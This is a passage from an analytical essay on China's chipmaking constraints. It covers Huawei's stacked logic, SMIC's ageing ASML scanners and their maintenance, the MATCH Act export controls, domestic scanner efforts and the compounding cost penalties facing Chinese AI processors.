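A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, or about 8 watts per square centimetre. The accelerator card with Huawei's 950PR draws 600 watts. If all of that went into its two 400 mm² dies, they would produce 75 watts per square centimetre. Folding the same logic into half the footprint would double this to 150. Even if folding cut power by 41%, as Huawei reports for its phone cores, the result would be 89, still above the original 75.

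Huawei answers the heat objection with its phone measurements. According to TrendForce, moving data takes more than 80% of the energy in parts of the Kirin chip, and shorter wires reduce that energy. The NPU's power density fell by 73%, but Huawei measured this at equal performance and a much lower clock speed. Huawei concedes in the same paper that power could rise if designers use all the time they save to run a faster clock, and operators of AI processors will usually want the speed.

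Cooling also depends on where the hot circuits are. The Kirin's compute die is on top, with mostly cache beneath it. If both layers of an AI processor do arithmetic, heat from the lower one has to pass through the upper one to reach a cooler on top. Power comes from below, so the upper die's share has to pass through the lower die. Supplying 600 watts at 0.75 volts requires 800 amperes, about 70 times the current in the phone chip. Huawei plans to supply power from the back of the die and convert voltages inside the package.

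Alignment is already difficult at phone scale. In He's paper, the alignment error is under 0.5 micrometres. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius, so if one 300 mm wafer is 1°C warmer than the other, their edges are 0.4 micrometres out of line. Warping adds further error, and the planned 0.72 micrometre spacing will leave less room for error.

Design software is another uncertainty. Ordinary tools arrange cells on one layer, but folding requires tools that balance timing and heat across two. The STEEL Team and colleagues mention a prototype tool from Peking University, while TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* calls the progress of Chinese design software the biggest unknown. It adds that similar stacking ideas have made little headway in five decades because of cost and heat.

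Huawei plans to stack the logic in several generations of phone chips before it does the same in an AI processor, the Ascend 990, in about 2030. Phone chips are small and produce little heat, and Huawei sells enough of them for its engineers to gain plenty of experience with stacking. Until the Ascend 990, its AI processors will keep their logic dies side by side.

Companies with better tools are stacking logic sooner. AMD's MI450X already stacks denser dies than SMIC can make, and Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that two layers made on that process would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, nearly four times as many as the unfolded Ascend 970 of the same year. Two full layers made on SMIC's projected N+5 process would hold about 327 million.

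## Stockpiled, ageing and home-built machines

SMIC can fold and stack its chips, but it still has to print every layer with a scanner. Export rules determine which new scanners it can buy. Its output now depends on the scanners it already owns, and in five years will depend on whether those still work and whether Chinese companies can build more.

### Buying ahead of the rules

ASML's annual reports show how heavily Chinese factories bought while governments were tightening the rules.

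| Year | ASML's sales to China | Share of ASML's total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |

The same thing happened with other tools. SEMI put spending on chip-making equipment in China at about $28 billion in 2022 and $50 billion in 2024, though those figures include foreign companies' factories there.

The Netherlands began requiring export licences for the newest immersion scanners in September 2023, but ASML had licences to keep delivering some of them until the end of the year. Chinese customs data show a rush to import machines before that deadline. In December, China imported about $1.1 billion of lithography machines from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier.

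Not all of this was stockpiling. ASML said at the time that it could previously fill only about half of its Chinese orders, and caught up when customers elsewhere postponed theirs. Many of the scanners went to makers of ordinary chips. China's share of ASML's sales had fallen to about 16% by the first half of 2026, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

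A stockpiled scanner is worth less than one installed in a factory. SMIC has said that some of its key machines are waiting for supporting equipment. ASML's engineers normally install and calibrate new scanners, so a limit on servicing could keep China from using machines it has already paid for.

### What keeps a scanner accurate

Scanners last for decades with regular maintenance, but some parts wear out within about a year without it. An immersion scanner's laser fires around 6,000 pulses a second. At a scanning speed of 0.8 metres per second, printing one full-size field takes about 290 pulses, and a wafer with 96 fields takes about 28,000. If the scanner processes 275 wafers an hour for 80% of the year, the laser fires more than 50 billion times. The laser's gas chamber lasts for tens of billions of pulses, so the factory needs a new one roughly every year. The two main suppliers of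 these lasers are Cymer, an American company owned by ASML, and Gigaphoton of Japan.

Other parts wear more subtly. The wafer rests on a table covered in tiny pins, and as they wear down, it no longer lies quite flat and its pattern shifts. A 300 mm wafer also becomes 8 nm wider if it warms by a hundredth of a degree. Sensors and software correct for much of this, but engineers have to keep recalibrating them.

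Lost uptime mainly reduces output. If a scanner runs 60% of the time instead of 80%, it exposes a quarter fewer wafers. The scanner's cost per pass rises from about $7 to $10, which adds only about $80 to a wafer that needs 34 exposures.

Lost accuracy is far more damaging. Mack and Adel's formula for cutting lines at a 28 nm pitch shows how quickly failures increase as overlay gets worse. The table treats the overlay figure as three standard deviations and assumes perfect average alignment.

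| Overlay | Failed cuts per billion | Failed cuts on a chip with 100 million cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 nm | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 3 nm | 23 | 2.3 |
| 4 nm | 4,900 | 490 |
| 8 nm | 12 million | 1.2 million |

About 95% of chips would have no failed cuts at 2.5 nm, but only 10% would at 3 nm. The drop would be somewhat less steep in a real factory, because N+3's lines are slightly more than 28 nm apart and designers can leave more room around the cuts. Even so, a drift of half a nanometre, which wouldn't matter on a layer with an 80 nm pitch, could make a scanner useless for the tightest layers.

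Nobody has published the rate at which China's roughly 350 immersion scanners would fail without foreign service. If a tenth dropped out each year, about 207 would be left after five years. SMIC would need only 25 to 38 scanners to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month, even if they ran at half their rated speed. The government could therefore protect the advanced lines for some time by taking machines and spare parts from factories that make simpler chips. A servicing ban would then hurt makers of chips for cars and appliances before it hurt Huawei. However, parts don't always fit other models, and only some of the 350 scanners are accurate enough for N+3.

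### The controls in December 2026

The Dutch, Japanese and American controls on scanners remain in force, and ASML still can't sell EUV machines to China. But Chinese chipmakers continue to buy plenty of less advanced DUV machines, according to The Straits Times. Licensing also affects servicing, because ASML needs Dutch licences for controlled spare parts and software.

The US government has loosened some rules, but these changes did not give SMIC better tools. In 2025 it withdrew the open-ended permissions that let Samsung and SK Hynix equip their factories in China, but then gave them annual approvals. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 processor to China case by case.

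Congress may tighten the equipment rules considerably. In April 2026, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the MATCH Act to make allies align their controls with Washington's. The senators wanted to ban the sale and servicing of chip-making equipment in countries such as China, according to *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), an Associated Press report in ABC News. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that by July, lawmakers were trying to attach the act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill.

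On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill text that negotiators had agreed, which included the act. That morning, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had quoted Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, who thought the act was too broad and might miss the bill.

*Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act would give allies 150 days to match US controls on advanced chip-making equipment, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' tools. Anyone servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories would need a licence. The rules would expire after five years. Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) adds that the bill names ASML's immersion scanners and advanced bonding machines.

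| | In force | Under the December bill |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | No sales to China | No sales to China |
| Immersion scanners | Dutch or Japanese licence for the more accurate models | Controls across China, with US rules if allies don't match them |
| Servicing | Licences for Americans at advanced factories, and for controlled Dutch parts and software | US licence at Chinese chip factories |
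| Advanced bonding machines | Uncontrolled, according to Epoch AI | Controlled |
| Existing foreign-owned factories in China | Yearly US approvals for Samsung and SK Hynix | Exempt from the new controls |

Country-wide controls would be a significant change because US rules for somewhat older immersion scanners currently depend on what the buyer's factory makes. A company can therefore buy a machine for 28 nm chips and later use it for 7 nm ones. Controls on bonding machines would affect Huawei's stacked logic chips and China's efforts to make HBM.

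Both chambers still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign it. As of 9 December, the House could vote within days. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that negotiators had weakened the original equipment provisions, according to Busan Ilbo. How much a servicing licence matters will depend on how often officials grant one.

The Dutch government is trying to stop the MATCH Act. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the act "extremely ill-advised". ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. The investment research firm Morningstar estimates €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, while IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the figure at up to $9 billion. But Morningstar thinks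 ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere because demand is strong.

The 150 days could set off another rush to buy. If Morningstar's figure is for one year, ASML would normally sell China €2 billion to €3 billion of equipment and services in 150 days. If China spent all of that on immersion scanners at $70 million each, it could buy roughly 30 to 45. The real number would probably be lower, because ASML can't build scanners much faster at short notice and the Dutch government could refuse licences.

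### Series production in Shanghai

China's best hope of replacing those machines is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which two state-owned shareholders founded in August 2023. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July 2026 that the company is leading production of Chinese immersion scanners. It has absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's longest-established scanner maker, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to SiCarrier. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner designed for 28 nm chips.

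The Information first reported that production had begun, with about five machines planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The planned buyers included SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. A few days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines and that testing in factories had begun. That would mean the company had delivered its planned output for 2026 by July. Reuters' source still expected the machines to need more testing and said they were far from matching ASML's.

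*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a move towards limited commercial deployment, which is more accurate than press reports that called it mass production. ASML sold 279 DUV scanners of all kinds in 2025.

Aishengna has published no specifications. The nearest official figure is in a 2024 catalogue from China's industry ministry, which lists a dry 193 nm scanner with an overlay of 8 nm. The table compares that scanner with two ASML immersion models.

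| | ASML NXT:1980Di | ASML NXT:2050i | Chinese dry scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay, both layers on one machine | 1.6 nm | 1.0 nm | not given |
| Overlay, layers on different machines | 2.5 nm | 1.5 nm | not given |
| Overlay, method unspecified | – | – | 8 nm |
| Wafers per hour | 275 | 295 | not given |

An immersion scanner should be more accurate than the dry model, since its finer lines are of little use otherwise. But SMIC would have to improve on 8 nm roughly threefold to match a model ASML introduced in 2015.

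Forecasts made before and after the announcement look much more pessimistic than the headlines. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to reach commercial scale in immersion lithography in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). In *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, James (2026) forecasts the first viable Chinese scanner capable of 7 nm for 2038. Five machines under test are not commercial scale, although ChinaTechNews presents the July news as an embarrassment for the forecasters. The deliveries suggest that a machine able to print ordinary 28 nm chips may arrive before the mid-2030s, but they provide little evidence about 7 nm.

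JPMorgan Chase's analysts pointed out that a factory needs yield, overlay, throughput and reliability "over thousands of wafer runs". Similarly, an analyst Lee interviewed said China now has to show it can make the machines reliably and reach competitive yields.

### How a worse scanner can still help

Suppose a Chinese scanner costs $35 million, half as much as ASML's, but processes 100 wafers an hour and runs 60% of the time. The scanner cost per exposure would be about $13, compared with $7 for ASML's. Over 34 exposures, that would add about $200, or 2% of a $10,000 wafer, which SMIC could easily afford.

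Capacity is a bigger problem. Each of these machines would do 27% as much work as an ASML scanner, so the 20 planned for 2027 would equal five or six of ASML's and replace less than 2% of China's fleet. China's total capacity would shrink if scanners failed faster than that, even if Aishengna's line ran to plan.

SMIC would lose the most by using Chinese scanners to cut its tightest lines. At an overlay of 4 nm, the failure rates in the earlier table would leave almost no working chips. Upper layers tolerate much more error. N+3's M4 to M6 wires need only one exposure each, and the layers above those are looser still. SMIC could print all of these on Chinese scanners and save its ASML machines for the tighter layers.

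Ten ASML scanners can support about 47,000 wafers a month if each wafer needs 34 exposures. If Chinese scanners took over ten of those exposures, the same ASML scanners could support 67,000. This would take 15 Chinese scanners at the assumed speed and uptime. SMIC would also have to match patterns across two makers' machines, whose lenses distort the image differently, which would take its engineers' time away from other faults.

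So a home-built scanner could raise SMIC's cost per wafer and still increase its output. It would also give Chinese chipmakers an alternative if foreign governments cut off sales or repairs. But the factories would still need foreign materials. According to James, Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV scanner earlier that year. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the machine was still years from production.

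Besides a light source, an EUV scanner needs mirrors that are hard to make. It uses mirrors instead of lenses because glass absorbs light at 13.5 nm, and even a good mirror reflects only about 70% of that light. After 11 reflections, counting the mask, about 2% is left. If each mirror reflected 65%, less than 1% would be left, and each exposure would take more than twice as long. The mirrors also have to be smooth and well aligned enough to form an image, and producing EUV light doesn't show that a machine can do that.

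ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers began selling chips made with EUV in 2019. China may need less time because it knows the method works and has people who have done it before. But "working chips" could mean a few test chips, while a factory needs machines that run all day.

A poor EUV scanner could make chips more expensive than multiple patterning does. A $200 million scanner that runs half the time and processes 20 wafers an hour would cost about $460 per pass. Other equipment and running costs would add $90, for a total of $550, compared with $308 for making the same 32 nm layer with SAQP and three immersion cuts. The scanner would need to process about 42 wafers an hour to match the cost of multiple patterning. China might still run it at a loss, to learn from it or to reach densities that are impractical with immersion.

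### Etching, deposition and inspection

Chinese toolmakers have made much more progress with other equipment. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that they had supplied about 35% of China's chip-making equipment in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, with shares above 40% in etching and deposition. Industry estimates have put their share of inspection and measurement equipment below 10%. ChinaTechNews reports that ASML has 98.7% of the immersion lithography market, so the Chinese share there must be tiny.

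Government policy is raising these shares. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China was requiring chipmakers to use domestic tools for at least half the equipment in new capacity, with exceptions for advanced lines that lack good substitutes. A Chinese etching machine counts the same towards the total whether a factory uses it for 28 nm chips or for N+3, so a high overall share can hide heavy dependence on foreign tools at the factories that make AI chips.

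Company announcements are even harder to interpret. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Chinese chip designer MetaX began mass production of its C600 processor in May on an "entirely domestic manufacturing process". This probably means that a Chinese factory makes the chip, but the factory's scanners may be foreign. None of the reports about Aishengna mentions a commercial chip made on its machines. The article also quotes a Chinese economist, Liu Gang, who concedes that China's advanced manufacturing still lags behind the world's leaders.

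The table shows how far each type of Chinese tool had got by early December 2026.

| Tool | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | Volume production, including some advanced tools |
| Inspection and measurement | Commercial sales, but a small share |
| Immersion scanner | First deliveries and factory tests |
| EUV scanner | Prototype that produces light, no working chips |

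The machines that Chinese suppliers make least well are the ones that matter most to N+3. SMIC can already buy Chinese machines for many of its extra etching and deposition steps, but it still depends mostly on ageing foreign machines for alignment and inspection.

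## Adding up the penalties against a moving frontier

SMIC pays more to process a wafer, fits fewer transistors on it and scraps more of the dies. These handicaps multiply, so together they cost more than their sizes suggest. The full cost of computing on a processor is:

cost per unit of computing = (wafer cost / good dies + memory + packaging) / performance + lifetime electricity

A processor with two logic dies pays for two, and lifetime electricity means the power bill for each unit of performance. The handicaps multiply inside the first term, where the cost of a working transistor is the wafer's cost divided by the number of transistors on its good dies. Compared with a leading chipmaker that uses wafers of the same size:

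relative cost per working transistor = relative wafer cost / (relative density × relative yield)

### A hypothetical follower

If a chipmaker's wafers cost 1.4 times as much as the leader's, with half the transistor density and 0.6 times the yield, each working transistor costs 1.4 / (0.5 × 0.6), or about 4.7 times as much. Separately, the three handicaps would raise the cost by 40%, 100% and 67%. Adding those percentages would give only 3.1 times the leader's cost, because the handicaps multiply.

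| | Wafer cost | Density | Yield | Cost per working transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| After the follower learns | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 2.8 |
| After the leader doubles its density | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 5.6 |

The follower's transistors become 40% cheaper to make, yet the follower ends up further behind the leader than it started. The same-density penalty, by contrast, would fall from 2.3 to 1.4 and stay there however fast the leader moved, if the wafer and yield ratios also held against an equally dense process.

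The last row assumes that the leader's denser wafers cost no more than its old ones. If they cost 25% more, the follower's relative cost falls from 5.6 to 4.5. It falls to 3.8 if they cost 50% more, and back to 2.8 if they cost twice as much.

TSMC's wafer prices have risen a lot. TrendForce relays two accounts of them. One puts a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000 and the other at $25,000 to $27,000, and both put a 2 nm wafer at roughly $30,000. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* gives a rumoured price of $45,000 for a wafer made on the 1.6 nm-class A16 process. TrendForce reports that J.P. Morgan expects TSMC to raise its advanced wafer prices by another 8 to 10% in 2027.

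N3P is about 63% denser than N5. If an N5 wafer costs $17,000, the price per transistor fell by between 2% and 28% from N5 to N3P, ignoring any difference in yield. That price may now be rising. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 to make on N5 and about $11 on A16, though he is more confident of the direction than of the exact figures. If he is right, a follower whose transistors cost 2.8 times as much as N5's would have transistors that cost only 1.4 times as much as A16's, even if it had not improved at all.

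The hypothetical wafer ratio of 1.4 also overstates SMIC's disadvantage compared with the frontier. An N+3 wafer might cost $12,000, less than half the price of a 3 nm wafer. Assuming $26,000 for the 3 nm wafer, half the density and 0.6 times the yield, SMIC's working transistors cost about 1.5 times as much as TSMC's. This compares SMIC's costs with TSMC's prices because those are what TSMC's customers pay. The prices include a large profit, so the ratio of costs would be higher.

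### Computing per dollar

Computing has become cheaper much faster than transistors have. Epoch AI calculates that rated performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a range of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, the leader would cancel out the hypothetical follower's improvement from 4.7 to 2.8 in about 15 months.

Finer lines explain little of the progress at the frontier. In late 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much rated performance per dollar as its H100, though TSMC makes both chips on refined versions of N5, so lifting the equipment controls would not have given Huawei that gain.

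Huawei is improving its designs too, and plans to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. By then, a dollar would buy about three times as much computing if the current rate of improvement continues. So Huawei would keep pace only if the 970 cost at most a third more than the 950. That will be hard, because most of the extra performance has to come from putting more silicon in each package.

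### The whole processor

Logic dies are a small part of what an AI processor costs to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives these estimates:

| Part of a B200 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two logic dies | $900 |
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in packaging | $1,000 |
| Other parts | $500 |

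The logic figure assumes a $17,000 wafer and a die yield of around 60%, according to Epoch AI. The B200's cost breakdown isn't unusual. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of component spending across AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon at the end of 2025, and logic made up 13%.

A large penalty on logic is therefore a much smaller penalty on the finished processor. The next table applies the hypothetical penalties to a chip with as many transistors as the B200 and assumes that packaging ruins the same share of dies and memory.

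| Cost of logic | Processor, memory at the normal price | Processor, memory at three times the price |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Nvidia's | $6,400 | $13,700 |
| 2.8 times | $8,500 | $15,800 |
| 4.7 times | $10,600 | $17,900 |
| 5.6 times | $11,700 | $19,000 |

Tripling the price of memory raises costs more than the worst logic penalty does, and Chinese firms reportedly pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels. The table somewhat understates the follower's disadvantage, because at half the density the B200's transistors would fill about 3,200 mm² of silicon, and a package that large would cost more and fail more often.

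Nvidia sells the B200 for $30,000 to $40,000. Even the $19,000 processor costs much less to make than Nvidia charges, so a company willing to give up most of its profit could absorb the entire penalty and still undercut Nvidia. Making enough processors would be harder than competing on price.

### Adding the electricity

The last inputs to the formula are the power bills worked out earlier for Nvidia's GB300 rack and Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinets. This table covers five years and uses Epoch AI's assumed prices of $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT. It also uses Epoch AI's speed ratings, which are higher than Huawei's own. Matching the rack's 4-bit arithmetic therefore takes 486 Ascend chips instead of the roughly 600 that Huawei's ratings imply, and the power bill shrinks in proportion. The lower figures for Huawei assume the half-price electricity that some Chinese provinces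 offer, while Nvidia's user pays full price.

| | Chips | Electricity | Total | Relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GB300 rack | $2.9 million | $0.6 million | $3.5 million | 1 |
| Huawei, equal memory bandwidth | $2.9 million | $0.5–1.0 million | $3.4–3.9 million | 1.0–1.1 |
| Huawei, equal 4-bit arithmetic | $9.7 million | $1.6–3.3 million | $11.4–13.0 million | 3.3–3.7 |

The totals leave out buildings and networks, and they depend heavily on the price of the 950DT, which Huawei has never published. If the chip cost $30,000, the ratios would rise to about 1.5 for bandwidth and 5 for arithmetic.

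Electricity is the smaller item in every row. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 MW. At the two electricity prices used here, the electricity to run it at full power for five years would cost $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion, or 11 to 21% of the price of the hardware.

The same study found that leading AI supercomputers also became more efficient, doing 1.34 times as much computing per watt each year, almost entirely because of better chips. At that rate, a machine that matches the frontier today would, in five years, use 4.3 times as much electricity as the frontier for the same work. Foundries claim that each new process cuts power per transistor by 20 to 30%. TechInsights' *It's Getting Hot In Here* treats that estimate as generous because it ignores rising resistance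 in the wires. With a new process every two and a half years, these savings would account for at most half of the improvement, and Huawei can pursue the rest through design.

### A forecast from 2020

Electricity plays a much bigger role in the best-known early estimate of the cost of using older chips. In *Why AI Chips Matter*, Khan (2020) argued that state-of-the-art chips were at least ten times as cost-effective as similar older ones over a typical three-year life. The longer study behind that brief, which CSET published the same month, attributed the difference to the huge power bills of older chips, whose transistors are larger and slower.

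Silicon prices could not have produced a tenfold gap among the newer processes. In the study's model, a TSMC wafer cost $3,984 on the 16/12 nm process, $9,346 at 7 nm and $16,988 at 5 nm. For a large processor with a fixed number of transistors, the cost per chip was $331, $233 and $238 respectively. Moving from 16/12 nm to 7 nm therefore cut the cost by 30%, but moving to 5 nm did not reduce it further.

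Scotten Jones, who sells a rival cost model, found several faults in the calculation. The study assumed that machines lose about 25% of their value a year on every process. Jones pointed out that TSMC writes off equipment evenly over five years and buildings over ten, after which they no longer add to its reported costs. The study also assumed the same profit margin on every process, although TSMC earns higher margins on old ones. He concluded that the model's prices were too low for 90 nm wafers and too high for 5 nm ones. Correcting both prices would make the older process look worse, which helps Khan's case.

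Khan counted every process of 16 nm or below as state of the art, including N+3. The tenfold figure therefore can't be used to compare N+3 with TSMC's newest process.

Khan's forecast of what China could make has held up poorly. He wrote that a concerted effort by the United States and its allies could keep China from producing state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade. By 2022 SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. Khan could fairly answer that the effort he had in mind hadn't happened, since the Dutch controls on immersion scanners began only in 2023. But his forecast was about whether China could make the chips at all, and the controls have had more effect on how many it makes.

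### Who pays

SMIC's accounts show no sign of financial strain. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 29.9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 22.0% a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Revenue reached $3.19 billion. SMIC attributed the higher margin to increased utilisation and a different mix of products. It ran its factories at 97.3% of capacity, which spread depreciation, about 42% of its production costs, over more output. SMIC expects the margin to fall to between 26% and 28% in the fourth quarter.

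We can't learn much about N+3 from these figures, because SMIC doesn't report its advanced processes separately. 凤凰网 calculates that the company earned about $1,008 per 200 mm-equivalent wafer. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so the average for that size is about $2,270. That is less than a quarter of the $10,000 an advanced wafer might sell for, so most of SMIC's wafers clearly carry ordinary chips.

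Still, SMIC's accounts provide a rough test of whether it loses money on advanced wafers. If it sold 20,000 to 45,000 of them a month at $10,000 each, they would bring in 19 to 42% of its revenue. If they earned no gross profit, its other wafers would need a gross margin of 37 to 52% to produce the total gross profit it reported. That seems high for ordinary chips, so SMIC probably covers its production costs on the advanced ones too.

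SMIC's customers are paying more. In August 2026 its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that the company would raise wafer prices in the third quarter, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). 3DTested's *China chipmaker SMIC raises wafer prices by about 10%* reports that an earlier increase of about 10% fell mainly on Chinese chip designers and memory makers. Many buyers accepted higher prices in return for long-term supply. They can easily afford the increase for an AI processor, because if logic is 13% of the cost of its components, a 10% rise in wafer prices adds only 1.3% to that cost. The increase would affect phone makers and designers of cheap chips more.

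The state's share is harder to measure. SemiAnalysis attributed SMIC's rise partly to large state subsidies, along with engineers hired from TSMC and the company's own expertise. SMIC's profit for the first nine months of 2026 was 7.31 billion yuan, or 5.63 billion without one-off items, according to *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026). Government grants probably explain little of the difference, although Chinese accounting rules count some of them as one-off items. Most of the difference arose in the second quarter, when one-off items added 1.35 billion yuan, about $195 million. SMIC's share of the profits of associated companies that quarter was almost the same, at $194 million, and came mainly from investment funds.

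Much of the support doesn't come as grants. Other shareholders in SMIC's subsidiaries, including Chinese state funds, were entitled to 34% of its third-quarter profit, or $223 million. They help to pay for factories that SMIC would otherwise have to finance alone. A fund that accepts a poor return is subsidising the company, even if the accounts don't record a subsidy. Some provinces also subsidise buyers, by halving electricity prices for users of Chinese chips. So buyers and the state seem to bear most of the penalty, which has had little effect on SMIC's margins lately.

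### What the penalty achieves

Chris McGuire thinks the controls are limiting China's total computing power and will continue to. In an article for CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations), he argues that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. The US government had already decided to loosen its chip controls, partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. The best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and the companies' own plans imply a gap of seventeen times by 2027. Epoch AI estimates 17.5 times for 2027 and puts Huawei's total output this year at less than 4% of Nvidia's. In its very optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18% as much computing power in 2030 as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

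One reply is that China can simply pay. In February 2024 Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, wondered whether SMIC's 5 nm work was a demonstration for the government's benefit. "If money is no object, then it might happen," he told the Financial Times, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. Huawei has since sold far too many phones for SMIC's advanced processes to be just a demonstration. Huawei's CloudMatrix already gets performance through extra spending on chips and electricity. Nvidia's profit margin also supports this view, because it leaves so much room for a less efficient rival.

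Some of the best evidence for it comes from supporters of the controls. Analysts at the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell, Chinese AI developers could build supercomputers to match the top American ones. Training would cost them about 50% more, and inference would cost one to five times as much, depending on the work. A rich country could afford the extra 50% for training.

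The analysts meant this as a warning against selling the chips. They argue that America's main advantage over China in AI is its access to large quantities of advanced chips, and that a subsidy can't buy chips nobody can make. This is a good answer for the next few years, since even smuggling memory on a huge scale would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. It is less convincing as an argument about scanners, because memory currently limits Huawei more than scanners do.

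A third group holds that the restrictions are building up the industry they were meant to hold back. Industry observers told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the shift to domestic chips had become irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, cites SMIC's record revenue as support and notes that 90.8% of it now comes from Chinese customers. This is weak evidence about advanced chips, because the demand Zhao described was for parts that work alongside AI processors, such as power-management chips, speciality memory and controllers, which SMIC can make on older processes.

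Huawei's history is better evidence. Before the controls, it was one of TSMC's largest customers, according to the STEEL Team and colleagues. It lost access to TSMC in late 2020, and SMIC gained a customer with a large budget and no alternative supplier. Chinese toolmakers gained customers in the same way, and their share of the country's equipment market has grown quickly.

Those who favour controls answer that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2019 and would have paid for one regardless. They also question how good China's rival industry is. TechInsights' newsletter *The Chip Insider®* called it "silly" to portray Chinese technology that is years behind as shockingly close to the West's. Both points have some merit, but neither explains why Chinese chipmakers mostly bought foreign tools while they could.

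The observers' claim also undercuts the case for relaxing the controls, which is what critics usually want. If Chinese firms will keep replacing foreign equipment with domestic equipment whatever Washington does, relaxing the rules won't slow them, and China would get better machines as well as its own industry. The case for relaxing the rules depends on a weaker claim, that Chinese firms would still choose foreign equipment if they could rely on getting it. After seven years of tightening rules, they have good reason to doubt that they can.

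McGuire and his critics could both be right, since the controls may cut China's computing power this decade and leave it with a stronger equipment industry in the next. How much each effect matters depends on when one expects advanced AI to be most important, which can't be determined from chip economics.

### Ten thousand chips or ten million

Cost is almost irrelevant for many military uses, although the US government gave military reasons for its controls. Suppose an armed force wants 10,000 Ascend 950s to run simulations or analyse images. At 20 processors per wafer, the order takes 500 wafers, which is less than a day's production at even the lowest estimate of China's advanced output. If the yield were ten times worse, the order would take about a week. If each processor cost $10,000 more than it should, the order would cost an extra $100 million, which is small for a major weapons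 programme.

Supporters of the controls can reply that the most valuable military AI may depend on large models, and that an army can't run a model its country never managed to train. That is plausible, but it means the controls work mainly by holding back the civilian AI industry.

If the trends up to March 2025 continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have 2 million chips and $200 billion of hardware, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. A 50% premium on that hardware would add $100 billion. Making enough chips would be an even bigger obstacle than paying for them. To match the 4-bit performance of 2 million of today's B300s, Huawei would need 13.5 million Ascend 950s, nine times as many chips as it is likely to make in 2026.

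Serving a model to the public is different because the cost recurs with every answer. A company with expensive computing has to charge more, serve fewer people or find someone to cover its losses. Huawei's 950DT comes closest to matching Nvidia on cost when a model is generating answers. But the 950DT needs scarce HBM, and half of the chips Huawei is expected to make this year are 950PRs, which have slower memory.
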